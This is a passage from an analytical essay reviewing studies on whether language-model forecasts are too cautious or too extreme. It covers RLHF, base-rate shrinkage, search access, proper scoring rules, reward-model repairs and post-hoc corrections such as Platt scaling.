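Alur and colleagues, who work at the investment firm Bridgewater, built their system from several copies of a language model, usually OpenAI's o3. Each copy searches the news and makes its own forecast. A supervising copy looks for disagreements and runs more searches to resolve them. Finally, the system extremizes the result with the formula that Baron and colleagues used, multiplying the log-odds by the square root of 3, about 1.73. (Statisticians call this kind of correction Platt scaling.)

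The correction improved the Brier score of the average of ten forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076 on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute updates with new questions. The correction always moves a forecast away from 50%, so the averages must have been too close to 50% on these questions.

Alur and colleagues write that models often turn a true probability of 85% into something like 60%. The correction suggests a smaller error, because multiplying the log-odds by 1.73 raises 60% to only 67%. Even the multiplier that would have worked best in hindsight, 2.27, raises it to only about 72%.

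Their appendix gives two examples of hedging. In the first, the model forecast whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over the next month. It estimated that such indexes rise in about 61% of months, then cut its initial forecast from 62% to 60% because of risks such as a stricter central bank. The index rose, but one outcome can't show that 60% was too low. The final forecast was almost equal to the model's estimated base rate, so this looks more like shrinkage than hedging toward 50%. If the true chance was 61%, correcting the forecast to 67% would have made it worse.

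In the second example, the model gave a 98% chance that César Cielo's world record in the 50-meter freestyle would stand for another month. It then lowered this to 97%, explicitly to hedge against unknowns. The record stood, and the hedge worsened the Brier score by 0.0005.

### Is RLHF the cause?

The corrected forecasts were averages, which can need extremizing even when each forecast in them is calibrated. Alur and colleagues also tried the correction on superforecasters' predictions for the same questions. These predictions were aggregates too, each the median of about eight people's forecasts. The best multiplier for them was 1.72, almost the same as the one used for the AI system. Since human forecasts needed nearly the same correction, needing it is not a sign of RLHF.

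Averaging probably doesn't explain all of the AI system's caution. When forecasts are averaged, the Brier score of the result is better than their average score by exactly the variance among them. A single forecast scored 0.1182, so the variance was about 0.0042, and a typical forecast was about 6.5 percentage points from the average. Forecasts this similar add little independent information, so their average should need little extremizing. The superforecasters also gained less from the correction. Even the best multiplier left their score above 0.1076, an improvement of less than 0.0034, compared with 0.0064 for the AI system. The single forecasts were therefore probably too cautious on these questions as well. Applying the formula directly to them would be a better test.

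The choice of questions may also matter. Many ForecastBench questions concern prices, records and other series over the same few weeks. If expected outcomes happened unusually often in that period, forecasts from both people and models would look too cautious. When Alur and colleagues fitted the correction to a different set of questions, it improved the score only to 0.1104.

An appendix compares six "base models", using the term for the model inside the forecasting system. All six, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, had already been post-trained. The report is good evidence that one system's averages were too close to 50%, but it can't show that RLHF caused this.

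### Overconfidence on market questions

Nel tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. The events resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended, and the models could not search for news. About 40% of the events happened, so always forecasting 40% would have given a Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better). Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better.

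Each model was instructed to answer "yes" or "no" and then to give its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". Some models seem to have misunderstood the second part.

| Model | Brier score | ECE | Answered "no" | Gave "yes" less than 50% | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.227 | 0.120 | 191 | 177 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.339 | 0.284 | 204 | 42 | 73.7% | 64.3% |
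| Qwen3-235B | 0.346 | 0.297 | 228 | 117 | 81.7% | 65.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.347 | 0.298 | 211 | 70 | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.433 | 0.395 | 231 | 1 | 80.1% | 65.3% |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, but its stated probability of "yes" was below 50% only once. It was probably reporting confidence in its own answer, so "no, 90" meant a 10% chance of "yes". The Brier score and ECE are calculated as if it meant a 90% chance of "yes". DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi seem to have mixed the two meanings, while Claude's numbers nearly always matched its answers.

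The average confidence figures are more dependable because they count forecasts of 10% and 90% alike as 90% confidence. By this measure, all five models were still overconfident, by 5 points (Claude) to 16 points (Qwen), but the error is much smaller than the ECE suggests for every model except perhaps Claude. A forecaster who was always 80% confident and right 65.3% of the time would have a Brier score of about 0.25. GPT-5.2 may therefore have been about as accurate as the base-rate forecast, although its Brier score of 0.433 implies that it was far worse.

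Claude's results are the clearest evidence of whether the forecasts are too extreme or too cautious. Its forecasts below 10% averaged 5%, but 19% of those events happened. Its forecasts above 90% averaged 95%, but only 70% of those events happened. Both sets of forecasts were too extreme, though they cover only 36 and 20 questions respectively. Because the base rate was 40%, moving these forecasts toward it is almost the same correction as moving them toward 50%, so we can't tell whether Claude neglected base rates or favored extreme numbers.

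### More evidence from 2026

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, also found overconfidence. They asked seven models for probabilities on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.104 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.164 for the much smaller Qwen3 8B. Averaging ten forecasts from Qwen3 32B lowered its ECE from 0.111 to 0.097 and its Brier score from 0.158 to 0.143. An average is less extreme than many of the forecasts in it, so this improvement is consistent with overconfidence.

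Some of this overconfidence may have come from overestimating the probability of rare events. After a standard correction, four models of quite different skill all had an accuracy of 82% or 83%. That would happen if only about 18% of the events occurred and nearly every corrected forecast fell below 50%. The correction would then have worked largely by moving forecasts toward a low base rate. It failed on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, where it raised Qwen3 32B's ECE from 0.097 to 0.148. Events seem to happen more often in Kalshi questions (40% of the time in Nel's sample).

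Four AI agents made the opposite error when they forecast soccer matches: they were underconfident. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok searched the web before each of the 104 matches and gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The outcome each agent thought most likely occurred 65% to 68% of the time, but the agents' expected calibration errors imply that their average confidence in it was roughly 55% to 59%.

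The betting market was underconfident too. Favorites with a market probability of about 48% won 62% of the time, and those at about 62% won 78%. The agents' probabilities for a win by the first-listed team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99, so their underconfidence may simply come from the market's. Luck could also explain part of the results, since it typically shifts the share of correct picks in 104 matches by about 5 percentage points. All four agents made the same pick in 92% of matches, so their results aren't four independent tests.

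A third study from 2026, Li, Li and Cong's *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, doesn't establish whether models' forecasts are too extreme or too cautious. It tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions without search. On events after the models' training, four Claude models beat the base-rate forecast, with Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192 against about 0.216. Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.210, which was too close to the base-rate forecast to distinguish from it, and the 7B version did worse, at 0.234.

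For Claude Opus, miscalibration accounted for only 0.012 of the Brier score, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 points between the forecast probability and how often the events happened. Li and colleagues describe the Claude models' forecasts as "hedged" because their errors were highly correlated across questions, but models that were overconfident about the same events would also make correlated errors. To tell whether the forecasts were too extreme or too cautious, we would need to know whether events given 80%, for example, happened less or more often than that.

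### The accuracy of the best current systems

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. The comparison relies on statistical adjustment because the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024.

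More recent results are similar. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialized systems.

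These reports measure accuracy, but not whether the remaining errors are too extreme or too cautious. ForecastBench's other questions, generated from databases of prices, conflicts and similar records, give a hint about shrinkage. On a preliminary ranking for these questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that language models have an advantage because the questions reward looking up data and establishing base rates. A system that consistently ignored base rates would be unlikely to do so well.

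Scores on the market questions are harder to interpret because entrants can see the current market price. *The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 market forecasts, found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the price. A model can be well calibrated on these questions just by copying the price, and can lose accuracy by forecasting above or below it. The best systems also combine several models' forecasts, so their calibration is weak evidence of how preference training affects a single model.

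One anecdote suggests that language models' forecasts are too cautious. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes an interest-rate cut that superforecasters considered 100% certain while an AI system's forecast fell below 90%. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, and a forecast of 100% looks best whenever the event happens.

### Why search might matter

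The studies that found caution gave their models access to news, while those that found overconfidence apparently did not.

| Study | Search | Forecasts tested | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues | Yes | Averages of ten | Too close to 50% |
| Ding and colleagues | Yes | Single, close to market odds | Too cautious about favorites |
| Nel | No | Single | Too extreme |
| Dai and colleagues | None reported | Single and averaged | Single forecasts too extreme |
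| Li and colleagues | No | Single | Not measured |

Search can't be the whole explanation, because the studies also used different models and questions. But when Alur and colleagues ran their system on 64 live markets, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so without search the system must often have been confident and wrong. The extremizing step, if they left it on, would have made those errors worse. The system was too cautious on ForecastBench, where it used search, but appears to have been much too bold on these markets without it.

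A model could be too extreme on some forecasts and too cautious on others if it adjusts too little for the quality of its evidence, as Kahneman and Tversky's participants did. For example, a model that gives an 80% chance with or without the latest news may be too cautious when it has the news and too extreme when it doesn't. No one seems to have tested this explanation for language models by comparing the direction of a model's errors on the same questions with and without search.

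Search may matter less when the answer depends mainly on a stable base rate. On ForecastBench, removing search worsened the system's Brier score only from 0.114 to 0.123. Errors can also vary by subject. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) tested a system based on GPT-4o on a small set of 72 events and found that its probabilities were too low for climate change and too high for energy. Pooling the two subjects could hide these opposite errors.

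### Hedged and insufficiently shrunk at once

For a rare event, a forecast can be too close to 50% because it was not shrunk enough toward the base rate. In the bankruptcy example, a model that took the bad news at face value would forecast 20% instead of 7%, and anyone checking for hedging toward 50% would call that forecast too cautious.

Extremizing this forecast by multiplying its log-odds by 1.73 lowers it from 20% to about 8%, which happens to fix it. The same correction makes the unshrunk forecast for the bill worse.

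| Event | Base rate | Properly shrunk | Model's forecast | After extremizing | Expected Brier score before | Expected Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 2% | 7% | 20% | 8% | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| Bill | 30% | 60% | 80% | 92% | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The model gives the base rate too little weight in both cases. If more than about 78% of a benchmark's questions resemble the bankruptcy and the rest resemble the bill, extremizing improves the average score, and the model looks too cautious. If the share is lower, extremizing worsens the average score, and the model looks overconfident. A model that behaves the same way on two benchmarks could therefore look too cautious on one and overconfident on the other.

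The swimming record may be a real case of this. It had stood for 14 years, which the model converted into a 0.13% chance of being broken in any given week. At that rate, the record had about a 99.4% chance of lasting another month. The Paris Olympics fell in that month, which was a good reason to forecast somewhat lower. But when the model cut its forecast from 98% to 97% to be safe, it moved toward 50% and away from the base rate.

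We don't know how much of the hedging that Alur and colleagues found was of this kind. Their correction helped most on forecasts between 60% and 80%, which can't have been overestimates of rare events. They could have been underestimates of events that nearly always happen, such as a company surviving the year, if the model gave bad news too much weight. Or the model's forecasts for ordinary events may just have been too cautious. Sorting the questions by base rate before measuring calibration would help separate these explanations.

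## Remedies and how well they work

Many remedies for overconfidence make forecasts less certain, which moves them toward 50% rather than toward the base rate. For an unlikely event such as the bankruptcy, this raises the forecast when shrinkage would lower it. A remedy can therefore improve calibration on exam questions without correcting a forecast that neglects the base rate.

### Changing how raters judge forecasts

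The easiest change is to have every forecast state a probability and omit phrases such as "I'm not sure", which lowered people's opinion of advisers in Gaertig and Simmons's studies. This should avoid the penalty on verbal hedges without losing any information, but it does not stop training from penalizing the probability itself. It might even do harm, because a reward model that favors high numbers would have more numbers to score, as in the version of RLHF that Leng and colleagues tested, where prompts asked the model to state its confidence.

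Developers could also show raters how earlier forecasts turned out. In the experiments by Sah and colleagues, feedback made people less impressed by confident advisers, but those advisers differed by 65 points in confidence. Raters would need far more feedback to tell a shrunk forecast from an unshrunk one. If 60% is the right forecast for promising bills, it takes about 30 bills before the outcomes are typically 20 times as likely under a 60% forecast as under an 80% one. For the bankruptcies, it takes about 40 companies to distinguish 7% from 20% as clearly. The feedback should also include average Brier scores, because raters who learn only which forecast came closer to each outcome would learn to reward extreme forecasts.

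Grading forecasts in batches can help even before anyone knows the outcomes. The bold forecaster's probabilities for the 100 bills add up to 35 new laws (40 × 0.8 + 60 × 0.05), while the shrunk ones add up to 30. A rater who knows that about 30 such bills pass in a normal session can see that the bold forecasts are too high overall, which the rater couldn't see from any single forecast. Kahneman and Tversky's evidence that people notice base rates more when answering a series of similar problems also supports grading in batches. The check is crude, because forecasts that are too high for some bills and too low for others can still add up to 30.

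Once the outcomes are known, labels based on a batch's total Brier scores also favor the honest forecaster, but only if the events do not all depend on the same thing. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can reliably find the best forecaster if the events may be copies of one another, and 50 questions about stock prices in the same month are close to being copies. A batch label also doesn't show which answers made the batch win, so the reward model needs more data.

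### Score-weighted labels

A label for a single event can favor honesty if it reflects how much better one forecast scored. The lottery that Witkowski and colleagues designed for forecasting contests has this property, and developers could use it to label training pairs. With two forecasts and the Brier score, their rule becomes

P(A wins) = ½ + ½ × (Brier score of B − Brier score of A).

Suppose a forecaster believes p and reports q, while a rival reports r. The forecaster's expected chance of winning is

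½ + ½ × [(r − p)² − (q − p)²].

As with the Brier score, the best report is q = p, whatever the rival reports. Witkowski and colleagues prove that this holds even if the forecaster thinks the rival knows more. Subtracting one score from the other matters because, if each forecast's chance of winning were instead its share of the two scores' total, forecasters would gain by shifting their reports toward the less likely outcome.

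For an event with a true chance of 70%, the 70% forecast now beats the 95% forecast 45.6% of the time when the event happens and 70.6% of the time when it does not. Overall, it wins 53.1% of the time, compared with 30% when the forecast closer to the outcome always wins. The reward model's ranking also changes, because it follows average win rates, and forecasts with better expected Brier scores now always have higher average win rates. Among forecasts of 95%, 70% and 50%, the average win rates become 47.9%, 52.6% and 49.6%, so the 70% forecast, which matches the true chance, ranks first and the 95% forecast ranks last.

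These labels would protect a properly shrunk forecast because they depend on the outcome, not on anyone's taste, but they are noisy. If a lottery picks each winner, it takes about 1,000 pairs before the 70% forecast's lead over the 95% forecast is twice its standard error. For a bankruptcy with a true chance of about 7%, the 7% forecast beats the 20% forecast only 50.9% of the time, and reaching the same threshold takes nearly 13,000 pairs. A better-designed lottery would not help much. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no truthful rule for two forecasters and one event can pick the more accurate forecaster more often without sometimes favoring the less accurate one.

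Developers can avoid most of the noise by training on the probability that a forecast wins, instead of using that probability to draw a winner at random. If the event happens, the 70% forecast gets a label of 45.6%, and the reward model learns to predict that number. The average label is the same, but both examples now need only about 55 pairs.

The preference is still weak. A 53.1% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.125 points in the reward model, so ideal training with a drift penalty of β = 0.1 would multiply the honest forecast's odds by only 3.5. Developers would have to weaken the penalty to get a larger effect. They would also need separate comparisons for clarity, tone and reasoning, which the Brier score does not measure.

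### Repairing the reward

Leng and colleagues tried to remove reward models' preference for high confidence without using any correct answers. Their first method, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training before RLHF. (PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm they used.) They took pairs in which one answer was clearly better and made two copies of each answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. The reward model then learned to minimize

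−log σ(r(better, high) − r(better, low)) − log σ(r(worse, low) − r(worse, high)),

where r is its score for an answer and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The first term favors high confidence on the better answer, and the second favors low confidence on the worse one.

The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during RLHF. It removes the confidence statement from an answer, gets the reward model's score r for the rest, and calculates

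adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − ½),

where m is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the reward of an answer with an above-average score and lowers the reward of one with a below-average score.

The table shows how both methods affected directly given answers, averaged over the six sets of questions that Leng and colleagues used.

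| Training | Llama 3 8B ECE | Llama 3 8B accuracy | Mistral 7B ECE | Mistral 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.41 | 54% | 0.40 | 56% |
| RLHF with confidence requests | 0.46 | 54% | 0.41 | 55% |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 54% | 0.33 | 56% |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 54% | 0.35 | 55% |

With either method, both models scored about as well on two tests of general helpfulness as they did after ordinary RLHF. But calibration was still poor, and Llama's improved mostly because its confidence fell overall. With or without the repairs, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 54% to 56% of the time, where 50% is chance. PPO-C lowered the model's average confidence from about 95% to 87%, which would improve calibration if the model was overconfident throughout, but it didn't teach the model which answers to doubt.

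A version for DPO did better. Leng and colleagues added PPO-M's two terms to the DPO loss and used it to further train an already trained Mistral 7B. The ECE of its direct answers fell from 0.40 to 0.26, and the chance that a right answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one rose from 55% to 61%. About half of the ECE improvement came from the additional data, since further DPO training on the same pairs without the confidence terms lowered ECE to 0.32.

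PPO-C favors extreme confidence, which is a flaw for forecasts. The adjusted reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so a value between 0 and 1 is never the single best report. At full confidence the reward is 2r − m, and at zero confidence it is m, regardless of the answer's quality. If the expected value of r is even slightly above the average m, stating full confidence gives the highest expected reward.

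Suppose a model thinks its answer has a 60% chance of scoring one point above average and a 40% chance of scoring one point below. Compared with reporting a confidence of 0.5, reporting 0.6 gains an expected 0.04 points, while reporting 1 gains 0.2. Absolute error also rewards exaggerated confidence, and the solution is the same. A penalty of (s − z)², where s is the reported confidence and z is 1 for an above-average answer and 0 otherwise, would make 0.6 the best report.

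PPO-M has a similar bias. Its high confidence scores run from 7 to 10 and its low ones from 0 to 3, so the training data contain no middle values. If the reward rises or falls steadily between the two ranges, the best report is again at one end. The models in the experiments did not go all the way to 0 or 1, presumably because training stopped well before the optimum.

Both methods also use the preferences of the reward model or raters as the standard of quality. If raters prefer the 80% forecast for the bill to the 60% one, PPO-M treats the 80% forecast as the better answer and favors high confidence in it. So these methods can reduce a general preference for high confidence, but they can't correct the penalty that shrunk forecasts receive from raters who neglect base rates.

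Fein and colleagues repaired reward models without retraining them. They gave a model many answers with and without the phrase "I'm not entirely sure" and averaged its internal activity, a long list of numbers h, for each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed that direction with

h′ = h − α(p · h)p,

where p · h measures how strongly the activity points in the hedging direction, and α = 1 removes it completely.

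This reduced the penalty on hedged answers in all five reward models. Afterward, each model tended to score the direct version of a correct answer higher when it could identify that answer, and the hedged version higher when it could not. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

The same method was less reliable when Fein and colleagues applied it to confidence labels. Full removal raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Half-strength removal left the second model's correlation unchanged. At α = 1.5, the correlation was close to zero for every model. Removing too much erases useful confidence information along with the bias, and developers have to find the right strength for each model.

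Fein and colleagues did not train language models with the repaired reward models, so we don't know how much the repair would change the models' answers. The repair also concerns wording, so it would help "I'm not sure, maybe 60%" compete with "60%", but not 60% compete with 80%. A similar repair for shrinkage would be harder, because there may be no single direction for it. Shrinking toward the base rate lowers some forecasts and raises others, and a reward model would need the base rate to distinguish the two cases. Fein and colleagues also found that using this method to remove the tendency to agree with users had side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. A user who is sure the bill will pass could therefore still tip the reward toward 80%.

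### Training on outcomes

Developers can also drop the comparison and reward a forecast directly with a proper score. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, describe a method by Damani and colleagues (2025) that adds a term such as the Brier score to the usual reward for a correct answer. In its simplest form, a model that states confidence q receives

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

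where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The first part favors the answer most likely to be right, and the second favors stating the true probability. Such training may still make a model give its favorite answer every time, but it removes the incentive to claim 99% confidence in an answer that is right 70% of the time.

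For a yes-or-no forecast, the developer can use the proper score alone. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five such scores in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on 965 others, of which 28.5% resolved "yes". For each training question, the model wrote eight forecasts, and training made those with above-average scores more likely. The last column of the table shows how often an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that did not.

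| Score used in training | Brier score | ECE | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8), more weight on low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
| Beta(8,8), most weight near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 73.7% |

Always forecasting 28.5% would have scored 0.204. Training with the Brier score more than doubled the model's advantage over that forecast, from 0.018 to 0.039. The differences among the four best rules are small, and the main comparison used only one training run per rule.

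Under all five rules, a model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate, but the rules differ in how much they penalize particular errors. Suppose the right forecast is 1% and the model gives 5%. This error adds 0.0016 to the expected loss under the Brier score, a twenty-fifth of what giving the bill 80% instead of 60% adds. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, it adds about a quarter as much as the error on the bill. A developer who cares about rare events therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score. Beta(8,8), which puts little weight on low probabilities, improved calibration least.

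A common version of this training subtracts the group's average score from each forecast's score and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The division can undo the benefit of a proper score. With only two forecasts, it makes every difference in score the same size, so the result depends only on which forecast was closer, which favors extreme probabilities. The distortion is smaller with eight forecasts, but Turtel and colleagues left out the division to avoid it. They also dropped the penalty for moving away from the original model, which would have competed with accuracy.

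Training on outcomes can protect properly shrunk forecasts, since they score best on average. After training, the model gave many more low probabilities, as expected if it had previously given base rates too little weight. But it could also have learned to lean toward "no" in general, because only 27% of the training events happened.

Dai and colleagues provide some evidence of such a lean. They tested a version of Qwen3 32B that another team had trained on the outcomes of 5,120 news questions. On questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, its ECE was better than the original model's (0.046 compared with 0.111). On questions from Kalshi, where events seem to happen more often, both its ECE (0.159 compared with 0.097) and its Brier score (0.258 compared with 0.238) were worse. A smaller model, trained on a wider mix that included 52,000 open-ended questions, did better than its original version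 on both sets of questions. Varied training questions may help a model learn many base rates instead of one, though two models are too few to be sure.

Liu and Wang object that these rewards work poorly for long answers. A biography may contain 20 claims, each with its own probability of being right. Biographies written by the same model contain different claims, so their rewards differ mainly because of their content rather than their calibration. If 77% of claims are right on average, chance alone shifts the share of right claims in a 20-claim answer by about 9 percentage points. Stating 90% confidence in every claim instead of 77% worsens the average Brier score by only 0.017, which is easy to miss among such large differences. Liu and Wang also report that combining factual accuracy and calibration in one reward led models to state high confidence in everything.

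One remedy is to compare two copies of an answer that make the same claims with different confidence. A second language model raises the confidence of claims that a fact-checking system supports and lowers the confidence of the others, and DPO then trains the model to prefer the corrected copy. On biographies, this reduced ECE from 0.438 to 0.195. On another benchmark, ECE hardly changed (0.157 to 0.159), although the model got better at telling right claims from wrong ones.

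The objection applies to a long report with many probabilities but matters less for an answer with one forecast. The solution does not transfer directly, because correcting each forecast toward its outcome would teach the model to say 0% or 100%. Developers could instead pair copies of the same answer that differ only in their probabilities and use score-weighted labels.

Developers can sometimes avoid waiting for outcomes by using questions about past events. Turtel and colleagues built their questions from past news, gave the model only articles published before a cutoff date, and used later articles to determine the outcome. This works only if the model did not already learn the outcome in earlier training. All of their questions resolved within 7 to 90 days, so the model would have to generalize for its ten-year forecasts to improve. Outcomes are also scarce for the rarest events, since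 a dataset of 7,000 questions contains few disasters of any particular kind.

Judging by the results of Leng and colleagues, later preference training could undo the improvement, but mainly if the answers used in that training contain probabilities. Developers could avoid this by training on outcomes last, as Turtel and colleagues did with a model that had already finished its ordinary training.

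Developers could also exclude the probabilities from later rewards. After the calibration step, Liu and Wang trained their model for factual accuracy but applied the reward only to the words of each claim, not to the confidence scores or the reasoning about them. Expected calibration error did not rise, and on one benchmark it fell from 0.159 to 0.136. This is only indirect evidence about preference training, because the reward was for accuracy rather than raters' preferences. A preference for bold reasoning could still change the probabilities if the model bases its numbers on that reasoning.

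### Correcting forecasts afterward

The simplest corrections leave the model alone and adjust its probabilities with a formula. Temperature scaling divides the scores behind a model's answer probabilities by a number τ before converting them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, this divides the log-odds by τ, so a τ above 1 moves every probability toward 50% and a τ below 1 moves it away. Platt scaling can also shift all forecasts up or down. In its log-odds form, it is

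corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b.

Alur's forecasting system uses Platt scaling with a = 1.73 and b = 0. Developers choose the constants that work best on questions whose answers they already know. This takes almost no computation and works well when new questions resemble the old ones. In Dai and colleagues' tests, Platt scaling reduced Claude Sonnet 4's ECE from 0.104 to 0.034.

Constants fitted to one set of questions often fail on others, as they did when Dai and colleagues switched to Kalshi questions. Jin and colleagues found the same with exam questions. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of a Llama 3.1 model from 0.178 to 0.022 when they fitted τ to similar questions, but raised it to 0.251 when they fitted τ to a general question-answering dataset. Fitting τ to the general dataset made calibration worse for two of four models and better for the other two.

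Jin and colleagues proposed retraining the model to spread its probability more evenly among possible answers while keeping it accurate. With the same general dataset, this reduced the Llama model's ECE to 0.105 and lowered its accuracy by about two points. For Mistral 7B, ECE fell from 0.335 to 0.082, but accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. The method is designed to make the model less certain, and on a yes-or-no question the most even spread is 50%, whatever the base rate is.

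No single formula can restore a different base rate for each question. Shrinking a forecast in log-odds, with weight w on the evidence, gives

shrunk log-odds = w × (log-odds of the naive forecast) + (1 − w) × (log-odds of the base rate).

Platt scaling replaces the second term with the constant b, which is the same for every question. Suppose a model gives 20% to two events, one with a base rate of 2% and the other with a base rate of 30%. With half weight on the evidence, the first forecast should fall to 7% and the second should rise to 25%. A formula whose only input is the 20% forecast must give the same answer for both.

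If the two kinds of event are equally common, the best single answer is about 16%. Events with this forecast would happen 16% of the time, so the corrected forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, and a developer who checked only the ECE would think the problem was solved. But the correction would remove only about a fifth of the avoidable Brier score, because it would still give both kinds of event the same forecast.

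A better correction has to take the question into account. Dai and colleagues trained a small language model, with about a billion parameters, to produce a new probability from a question and another model's forecast. The training data included both outcomes and human forecasts. The model improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125, compared with 0.129 for Platt scaling. It also worked on Kalshi, where Platt scaling had failed, and reduced Qwen3 32B's ECE from 0.097 to 0.059.

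One test suggests that the small model works partly by supplying base rates. Given only the question, without Claude's forecast, it had a Brier score of 0.140, slightly better than Claude's own. Combining the two sources gave 0.126 in the same set of tests. This resembles shrinkage, with the small model's estimate in place of the base rate, although that estimate may reflect more about the event than how often similar ones happen. The method needs thousands of resolved questions for training, but it works on models whose weights are secret.

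Developers who have the weights can also blend the finished model with the base model. Hu and colleagues interpolated between the two sets of weights, with no further training. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy and ECE are for the MMLU-Pro exam. The last two columns show how often the model followed explicit instructions and how it scored on a test of toxic language (higher is safer).

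| Weight on the finished model | ECE | Accuracy | Instructions followed | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 0.02 | 42.4% | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 50% | 0.27 | 44.1% | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 90% | 0.43 | 41.4% | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 100% (finished model) | 0.53 | 39.8% | 77.1% | 86.4 |

An even blend of the base and finished models halved the ECE and was more accurate than either model, but it followed far fewer instructions and lost all of the safety improvement. Even a 10% share of the base model removed most of that improvement. The trade-off between accuracy and calibration was better for Llama 3.1 8B, where a 90% blend kept the finished model's accuracy on a set of reasoning problems and reduced ECE from 0.198 to 0.074.

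Blending changes the model itself, so unlike a global formula, it could in principle restore a different base rate for each question. This would work only if the base model's forecasts were well shrunk to begin with. Hu and colleagues measured the probabilities that models assign to exam answers, and blending may not improve the probabilities a model gives when asked whether a bill will pass.
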